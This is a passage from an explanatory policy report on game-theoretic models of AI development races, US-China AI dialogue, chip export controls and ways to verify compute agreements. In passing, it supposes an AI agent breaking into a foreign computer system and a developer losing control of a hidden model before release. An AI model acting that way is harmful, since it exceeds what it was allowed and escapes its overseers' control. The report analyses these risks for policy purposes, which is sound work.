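However, the conclusion depends on how likely the dangers are, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is. In the invented table with a loss of 200, going slowly is the better reply to a slow rival only if a lone racer would face more than about an 18% chance of disaster. A government that put the chance at 10% would still race. The danger to democracy may also be a weak deterrent, because the officials who decide whether to race could be the ones who gain the power.

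Root (2026) is less optimistic. His RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China. In the simplest game, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that doesn't follow human intentions, and the spread of dangerous systems to others.

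Repetition helped the bakers because the one who was harmed could respond the following Sunday, but a country facing a decisive new weapon may not get a chance to respond.

### Keeping pace with safety

A payoff table leaves out what rivals see each other do during the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down enough for safety research to catch up.

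Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its progress so far, so a pause leaves it unchanged. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1, so a firm that keeps racing always passes the threshold eventually. *Pacing* means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

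A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and then it can happen at any moment. The *hazard rate* is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β (beta) with its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

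Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, which the model doesn't require, the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Their profits grow by about 10% a year if both race and 5% a year if both pace.

If both firms pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Time is measured in decades, so this equals four years of profit at today's level. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but may end at any moment, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard), or 1/(2 + hazard).

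| Hazard | Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 0.4 | 0.444 | racing only |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.4 | 0.364 | racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 15% | 0.4 | 0.286 | pacing only |

The boundaries between these three regions are at hazards of 0.5 and 1. To see where the first comes from, suppose two firms are level with the threshold, and both pace for a moment instead of racing. Each firm gives up some growth in its own capability, but so does its rival, so the net loss in profit growth is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5. The benefit is avoiding the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms would rather race.

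Now suppose that a firm with a lead is level with the threshold and its rival always races. If the leader paces for a moment, it gives up growth and its rival doesn't. The loss is (1 − *g*)α, which is 1, so pacing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1. Both firms always racing is then no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that found itself in the lead would slow down for a while. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm wants to do what its rival does, as in a stag hunt. The two boundaries differ because each firm's progress takes profit from the other.

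In the pacing equilibrium, each firm's choice depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, so firms don't need to remember or punish past behavior. Firms pace when they are level with each other and with the threshold. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader either waits or keeps racing. A firm that breaks away from the threshold starts a race and gets the value of racing, which is lower than the value of pacing whenever the hazard is above 0.5.

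This works only if the firms start close to the threshold. AI that is already above it remains dangerous during a pause, and waiting also reduces growth. With these numbers and a hazard of 0.75, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety to catch up if that takes less than about ten months, and race if it takes longer. At a hazard of 1.5, they will wait up to about two years and three months. So even firms that agree completely about the danger may act too late to slow down.

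### The threat to race

Firms can also use threats like the bakers', which game theorists call *trigger strategies*. Fudenberg and Koh study the harshest version, a *grim trigger*, in which both firms pace, but if either ever stops pacing, both race forever.

The threat to race has to be believable, and it is when the hazard is below 1, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. In that range, pacing can last if and only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together at every level of capability they will reach. In the example, this requires a hazard of at least 0.5, the same boundary as before. When the hazard is above 1, the threat is no longer believable, because a firm with a lead would sometimes rather hold back, but the firms no longer need it.

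Firms in this model, unlike the bakers, see each other's progress continuously, so a firm that starts racing gains almost nothing before its rival does the same. The threat of retaliation is weaker if firms can hide their newest models.

Firms that cooperate may still develop unsafely. If they are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing dangerously far ahead of safety than by pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because its own comes later. In the example, this would require the discount rate and the hazard to add up to less than 2. A government that saw two developers cooperating would still need to find out what they had agreed to do.

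### Faster safety and more patience

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that match its speed give up less growth. If the safety threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the hazard boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Pacing then becomes possible at a hazard of 0.25, where only racing was before, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.75. Funding safety research could therefore change how firms behave as well as making AI safer directly.

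This has a limit when the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold. If the threshold moves almost as fast as a racing firm, the firm takes a long time to get dangerously far above it. If the hazard grows slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even then.

With a constant hazard, patience makes no difference, because the discount rate doesn't appear in either boundary. Patience matters when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst risks of a race then come late and impatient firms give them little weight. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a discount rate of 3, a growing hazard lowers the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would, and both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the discount rate fell to 2, the same growing hazard would be equivalent to a constant hazard of about 1.12, and pacing would be the only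 equilibrium. A company under pressure to show quick profits is therefore a less reliable partner than one that can wait.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need more advanced AI to study, a slowdown would also slow the threshold's rise. The model also assumes that firms earn a bit more as their AI improves and that nobody ever wins outright. If the first AGI let its owner shut out all competitors, as Tan assumes, the threat to race would come too late. The model therefore fits companies that compete for customers better than states that compete for a decisive advantage.

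The model may make cooperation look harder than it is, because firms in it lose only their own profits in a disaster. Executives who also cared about the harm to everyone else would be willing to accept a slower pace at lower hazards.

### Stopping for good

Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh had modeled firms that can stop developing new technology but can never restart. In that model, only development is dangerous, so once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

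Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. As AI advances, the hazard rises or the extra profit from further progress shrinks, until each firm would want to stop if its rival did. If one firm stops at that point, the other will too. Both know this in advance, so in every equilibrium both stop by then. They may still stop later than they would if they chose a stopping point together, because each ignores the profit it takes from the other.

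Two firms may keep racing even when both would do better by stopping, if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, if one unit of time is a year, firms discount profits at 10% a year and a disaster takes a year to arrive on average. If both stop at once, each gets the equivalent of ten years of current profit. If both race forever, each gets about 1.2 years' worth and a disaster is certain. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other firm, because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind and still face the danger from its rival's racing.

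When news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first. Whoever stops second keeps improving its technology until it learns that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore hold out in a *war of attrition*, where each side waits for the other to give in, even though waiting harms both. If news takes about five weeks on average, stopping second is worth about 0.6 years of current profit more than stopping first. But each year that both hold out costs them 7.5 years of current profit, so a month's delay uses up the advantage. With quick detection, the firms don't go much further than they would with perfect information.

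Stopping looks very attractive in the example because it removes all the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that remains after both firms stop. Stopping then only prevents the risk from growing, so a firm has more reason to stop if the risk is growing fast and less if it is already high. Suppose that firms discount at 10% a year, the hazard rises by one percentage point for each year of development, and another year of development would raise profits by 5%. A firm that already faces a 2% hazard stops, but one that faces a 20% hazard carries on because it doesn't expect to enjoy its future profits for long anyway. If existing AI is very dangerous, rivals may be less willing to stop making it more dangerous.

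### When rivals disagree about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh's models both assume that the firms agree on the hazard, and the table assumes that rivals agree on the loss. If they disagree, the less worried rival can draw the other into a race, as in the RAND model. For example, a rival that puts the loss at 100 races, so a rival that puts it at 200 races too. A rival that puts the loss at 300 would go slowly even though the other races. By its own estimate, it would end up with −52 instead of the 32.5 it could have had if both held back.

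The same thing happens in the model with a safety threshold. If one firm thinks the hazard is 2.5% a year and the other thinks it is 7.5%, the first gains by abandoning the slower pace and the second then races too, so the firm with the lower estimate sets the pace for both. That difference in estimates is small by the standards of the debate about AI.

Whether the more worried rival should hold back anyway depends on where the danger comes from. In the table, a rival that slows down alone still makes a disaster less likely, because each reckless project adds to the risk. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk depends only on the most advanced AI, so a firm level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down, even if it thinks the hazard is extremely high. A developer that expects disasters to come only from the leading system therefore has little reason to slow down alone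 unless it is in the lead.

Doubt about a rival's estimate of the loss can undermine a slower pace as much as real disagreement can. Two rivals may both put the loss at 200 and still race because each suspects that the other puts it at 100. Even if each knows the other's estimate, one may think the other doesn't, expect it to race out of fear, and race first.

*Racing to Ruin* includes a version of this problem in which each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Such a rival need not be irrational; it might sincerely think the danger is tiny. In the example above, if each firm sees less than about a 5% chance that its rival is reasonable, both race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if they can observe each other perfectly. With more trust, they may both stop. If each sees a 50% chance that the other is reasonable, and news of a stop takes about seven months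 to arrive, the chance that two reasonable firms both race forever is below 1%.

Those thresholds are low because stopping is worth so much in the example. More surprisingly, a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse, even though a larger one could make them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If news of what a rival is doing takes more than about two years and four months to arrive, the firms may both stop at once, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes less time than that but more than about seven months, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If it takes less than about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and trust a reasonable rival to follow.

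### Which equilibrium are the rivals in?

Rivals who agree about the risk and trust each other's judgement may still not know whether they are heading for a race or a slowdown, even if they watch each other. In the pacing equilibrium with a safety threshold, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, exactly as it does in the racing equilibrium. The leader can't tell which equilibrium they are in until its rival draws level, and by then the leader has given up its lead.

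Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same growth rates as before and a hazard equivalent to 0.9. The leader is at the threshold and has a lead over its rival of one year of full-speed development on the ten-year scale. If the leader paces, its rival catches up in two years. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing is worth 0.370 if the rival also paces once it catches up, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. The leader should therefore pace if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will do the same after catching up. At a hazard of 0.75, it would need to be about 69% sure. At 0.6, it should keep racing even if it is certain its rival would pace, because two years of slower growth and the loss of its lead outweigh the danger it avoids.

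## How does being ahead or behind change a government's willingness to slow down?

The leading firm in that example had to decide whether a slower pace was worth losing its lead. Governments face the same question, and the one that is behind also has to agree. The United States has far more computing power than China, so a halt today would leave the United States ahead. That makes a halt easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

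### Two unequal states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The model has four variables:

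- The *capability gap*, Δ (delta), combines computing power, research progress and national income. It is 0 if the states are level.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ (sigma), stands for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, though, one of the two states always builds it, so σ really measures how far luck rather than capability decides the winner.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. If a safe win is worth 100, the loser gets 100 × (1 − *W*).
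- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, *C*, is what each state loses in a disaster, on the same scale.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the gap between them. This probability is 50% when they are level and about 80% when the gap is 0.28 and σ is 0.2. A state that pauses takes no risk, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In return, a state that races while its rival pauses gains speed, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 2.1 when σ is 0.2.

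Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* is 1) and the laggard has a 20% chance of winning at equal speed. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance to about 35% by racing, so it owes about 42% of its wins to racing. But 15% of its wins turn into disasters, and in each of those it loses the prize of 100 as well as *C*. Pausing is better for the laggard when 0.15 × (100 + *C*) is more than 42, so *C* must be above 181.

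The frontrunner has much less to gain from racing. If the laggard paused, racing would raise the frontrunner's chance of winning from 80% to 89%. Only about 11% of its wins would be due to racing, while 15% of all its wins would end in disaster. It would therefore rather pause even if *C* were 0, meaning that a disaster is no worse than losing the race.

The paper's formulas give these minimum values of *C* for each state to pause:

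| Frontrunner's chance at equal speed | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 216 | 76 | 216 |
| 65% | 23 | 122 | 129 | 311 |
| 80% | 0 | 27 | 181 | 406 |

When the states are level, both race if *C* is below 76 and both pause if it is above 216. In between, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust, respectively. A large gap produces a fourth, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With an 80% frontrunner, this happens when *C* is between 27 and 181.

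A lead therefore has mixed effects on the chances of a moratorium. Both states have to want one, and the laggard is less willing to pause the further behind it is. The minimum *C* for a mutual pause rises from 76 between equals to 181 with an 80% frontrunner. Above 181, however, the two unequal states don't need to trust each other, because the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did.

A smaller prize for winning makes a pause much easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the laggard behind an 80% frontrunner will join a pause once *C* is above 97. A pause becomes harder when luck matters less. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, equal rivals need a *C* of at least 159 to pause, instead of 76, because cutting safety then gives a more decisive advantage.

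### How far to trust the model

The frontrunner's willingness to pause alone is the model's least convincing result. The model treats a one-sided pause as a fixed handicap that lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 80% to about 65%. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the American lead would keep shrinking for as long as the pause lasted. The model also makes a mutual pause look very attractive because it assumes that one state still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. If safety research made little progress during the pause, both states would have less reason to agree to one.

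The difference between the two states is more believable, because it only requires that the laggard rarely wins without taking risks, as is true of the weaker teams in Armstrong's model.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control over AI as more harmful, so a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and attracted over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in November 2023. But in their model the laggard is usually the one that has to be convinced, and most of this evidence is about Americans and their allies, although China did sign the declaration. The most recent government action they cite is from 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

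### What a freeze would lock in

In this model, a mutual pause leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged. That makes a pause attractive to a frontrunner, but it is also a laggard's main objection, because the laggard would give up its best hope of catching up.

For example, take the 80% frontrunner again and suppose that *C* is 100. Without an agreement, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which is worth about 60 to the frontrunner and 24 to the laggard. Each state will sign an agreement only if it expects to do better than this.

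| Terms | Worth to the frontrunner | Worth to the laggard | Who gains from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60 | 24 | |
| Both stop where they are | 80 | 20 | frontrunner only |
| Equal ceilings, so that the laggard catches up | 50 | 50 | laggard only |
| A ratio that leaves the frontrunner a 70% chance | 70 | 30 | both |
| Both stop, and the winner gives the loser 10% of the prize | 74 | 26 | both |

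Under *equal ceilings*, both states accept the same limit, such as a maximum amount of compute for training any one model. This looks fair and is easy to state, but its effect depends on where the ceiling is set. If the ceiling is close to the frontrunner's present level, the frontrunner stops while the laggard continues until it catches up. If the ceiling is so low that both states have already reached it, both freeze, and the frontrunner keeps whatever advantage it has in chips and skill.

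An agreement can set a *fixed ratio* anywhere between a freeze and equality, as naval treaties once did for battleships. The customs-based estimate of compute since 2022 puts the present ratio at about seven to one in America's favour. To accept that ratio, China would have to acknowledge its inferiority in writing, and any lower ratio would require the United States to cut back or let China grow. Each side's chance of winning also isn't proportional to its number of chips.

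The laggard would be tempted to break the 70% deal, because it could get about 33 by secretly racing and only 30 by complying. Without a threat of punishment, it would comply only if the frontrunner's chance fell to about 57%, but the frontrunner won't sign for less than 60%. So in this example, no division of the chances would both satisfy the two states and prevent cheating, unless something penalises a cheater.

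*Shared benefits* could solve this. If the winner gave the loser between about 7% and 29% of the prize, and a cheater forfeited its share, both states would do better by pausing than by racing. But a state with a decisive advantage could refuse to share the prize, and the loser couldn't force it to. Benefits provided during the pause, such as chips or access to the frontrunner's models, are therefore more believable than a promise to share later, though they would also help the laggard catch up.

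Real governments would also disagree about what they could get without a deal. Suppose the frontrunner expects 60 but the laggard thinks it is about to catch up and expects 45. They would need a total of 105 to agree, but a safe pause offers only 100. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, described a similar problem in a panel discussion reported by the broadcaster VOA. He said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

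### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years. If the restrictions work, they widen the gap, which makes the American government more willing to pause and the Chinese government less willing. Suppose that in the model *C* is 150 and export controls raise the frontrunner's chance from 65% to 80%. Both states pause at 65%, but the laggard races at 80%.

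Controls also give the leader something to trade, as long as the laggard wants the chips. The leader could sell more of them in return for limits on how the laggard uses them, and it would know how many it had sold.

As of late November 2026, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, but Epoch AI's figures on Huawei also suggest that China is a long way from replacing foreign supply. If so, the United States can still offer China valuable access to chips, but that access will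 be worth less as Chinese production improves.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

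Washington has not publicly offered to relax the controls in return for slower development. Trump suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would preserve the American lead without requiring China to limit anything. Bessent expects no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to the Bloomberg report in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

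### What the two governments say

Trump says the United States is ahead, but he doesn't behave like the frontrunner in the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China "and all others". In late September 2026, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen two months later, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint, which makes his position unclear.

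In the model, a frontrunner with that much confidence would gladly accept a mutual pause. Trump may not trust China to keep to one, or he may expect the American lead to shrink during one. He has also called the technology "almost completely good", so he may think that racing adds a lot of speed and very little risk. The model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that states can gain speed only by accepting more risk.

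Trump's belief that the United States is ahead seems to make him more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that this belief gave Trump more leeway to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In May, Bessent doubted that there would be discussions if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into the safeguards and then "roll those out to the world". A lead can therefore make a government more eager to set the rules without making it more willing to slow down.

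China's public statements are more favourable to regulation, but they don't propose slowing down either. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In September, the foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A country that is behind would have more allies at the UN than in talks between two governments.

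China may also want something other than the prize in the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, Beijing would give up less by pausing than the model implies. But Chinese companies do have such ambitions. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

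### The talks so far

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. Because it is part of the trade talks, officials could in principle bargain over chips and AI safety together, but neither government has said it intends to.

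Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost the same. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and promise a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions the pace of development.

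The incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent broke into a foreign computer system and the victim took it for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. The channel could reduce the risk of war during a race without giving either side a reason to slow down.

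Bessent set out American aims for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings while the two countries competed. Testing before release could delay a dangerous model, but sharing testing practices doesn't oblige anyone to wait for the results before releasing one.

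After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Volný's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also says Xi had agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems to cover more operations, but neither government has explained what would count as involvement or how the other could check. The understanding also does not limit how advanced either country's AI can become.

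The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report that Taiwan's UDN published a few days earlier. It is unclear from the public record whether the meeting took place or whether the officials discussed slowing down.

The agendas published beforehand don't include it. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent had said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"): how to classify risks, when and how to report incidents, and how to involve more countries.

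The legal scholar Gilad Abiri came closer to addressing pace in a Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), which proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared requirements could delay releases in both countries, but unless they also covered training, both could keep building more capable models in private.

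## Could rivals check that a slowdown is being kept?

If two governments agreed to slow down, each would want to know how long the other could secretly train models before anyone noticed. Catching a cheater eventually may not be enough, because it benefits from cheating until it is caught.

### How late is too late?

In the pacing model described earlier, two firms see each other's progress at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see only the AI models their rivals have deployed. Each new AI model stays internal for a fixed time, during which it earns nothing and endangers nobody. Rivals therefore discover a breach only after this delay, called the *monitoring lag*.

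Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing until the lag has passed and then races too. Both now move at full speed, so the cheat keeps its lead permanently. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, two years of secret racing give the cheat a lead equal to one year of full-speed development. With the same numbers as before (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with one unit of time equal to ten years), this lead makes the cheat's profits about 10% higher than they would be if the firms were level.

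For a constant hazard *h* and a lag *L*, those numbers make cheating worth

(1 − *x*)/(1.5 + *h*) + *x*/(2 + *h*), where *x* = e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*).

Cheating is worth 1/(2 + *h*), the same as racing together, if the rival notices immediately (*x* = 1), and 1/(1.5 + *h*) if the rival never notices (*x* = 0). Pacing is worth 0.4, so it can last as long as cheating is worth no more than 0.4.

| Hazard per year | Value of cheating if the rival notices at once | Value of cheating if the rival never notices | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
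|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.385 | 0.476 | about 10 months |
| 7% | 0.370 | 0.455 | about 2 years |
| 9% | 0.345 | 0.417 | about 6 years |
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.400 | no limit |

The longest detection lag at which pacing can hold is about 0.20 in the model's units when the hazard is 7% a year, and about 0.61 when it is 9%. Below 5% a year, pacing fails however short the lag is. Firms can tolerate slower monitoring when the hazard is higher because the race that follows discovery is also worse for the firm that cheated. Quick detection can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

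These limits would be shorter if cheating could win a decisive advantage rather than a modest market advantage. The model also assumes that a hidden AI is harmless until its owner deploys it. A real developer could use a hidden AI to speed up its research, which would widen its lead, or could lose control of the AI before release.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside body, such as the research organisation METR, that follows a company's work from the inside. This would shorten the lag, or remove it if the evaluator saw everything.

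### Can knowing more make a race worse?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. This seems to be the opposite result, but it concerns knowledge of capabilities rather than knowledge of whether rivals are keeping to a slowdown.

A team in Armstrong's model learns who is ahead and then chooses, once, how much safety to give up, so it can't respond to what the other team chooses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns that its rival has started racing and responds. The rival expects this response, so it may decide not to race.

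Inspectors who count a rival's chips to check that it is under a ceiling would usually also learn how strong the rival is. If they find that the race is close, both sides could be tempted to cut corners. Rivals could reduce this risk by having inspectors report only whether each side is under the ceiling. That is enough for a firm to carry out a threat to race if its rival goes over. It isn't enough when one side has fallen behind and the leader is waiting for it to catch up, because the leader then needs to know how strong the other side is.

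Even information about what rivals are doing can backfire when trust is low. In the earlier example, somewhat faster monitoring left each firm waiting for the other to stop first.

### Where are the chips?

Most proposed checks start with chips rather than electricity, which has too many other uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide checking an agreement into four questions. Did a developer do what it declared? Did the declared work follow the rules? Did its known data centres do anything else? Does it have data centres nobody knows about? A cheat will choose the kind of breach inspectors are least likely to catch, so if they would catch 95% of three kinds but only 30% of the fourth, the chance of detection is about 30%.

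A *chip registry* would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Owners would also declare their large data centres and what they use them for. The registry would show how much computing power each side admits to having, which inspectors need to know before they can look for anything missing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) still listed better chip tracking among the things governments should start doing. Registering new chips as they leave the factory would be fairly easy because so few companies make them. The weak point is the chips already sold, including smuggled ones. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for 58 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips each.

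*Inspections* could test the declarations. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspections could start immediately because they need no new technology. But they require the host's permission, cover only the sites that inspectors know about, and don't reveal what the chips are computing.

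Satellite images, power records and other public information can help find undeclared sites. Arms controllers use the term *national technical means* for methods like satellite imagery that need little or no access to the other country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates them from methods that need the suspect's approval or special hardware. Governments already have the tools for national technical means, and a data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to stronger checks.

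Small sites are a bigger problem. Developers are getting better at *distributed training*, which spreads the training of one model over several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that a state determined to cheat would probably work this way. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. To be safe, Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will lose hardly any efficiency, in which case an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

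Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was near that server, which would give its rough location without anyone entering the building. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that chips would probably need better protection against tampering than they had at the time for this method to work.

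### What are the chips doing?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try *compute accounting*, which means checking that a data centre's declared work uses up nearly all its capacity. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm that 20 million went on permitted work, at most 1.6 million could have gone on something else, which is too little for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But four such data centres would together have 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole country.

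Inspectors could confirm the declared work in several ways, and each needs more development.

Devices built into AI chips could record what the chips do. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a reliable log. *Confidential Computing* lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot safety test with Anthropic. This approach could give the clearest view of a chip's work, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack the current versions. New security features would also take years to have much effect, because most chips in use would be older. Even then, a rival might suspect that the features had a hidden purpose, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole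 structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. A *network tap* copies the data that passes between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could build taps with older technology that both sides can examine, and add them to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues say that such devices might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and install. That looks optimistic, because they also say that many questions about the difficulty, cost and time of using network hardware at scale remain unanswered.

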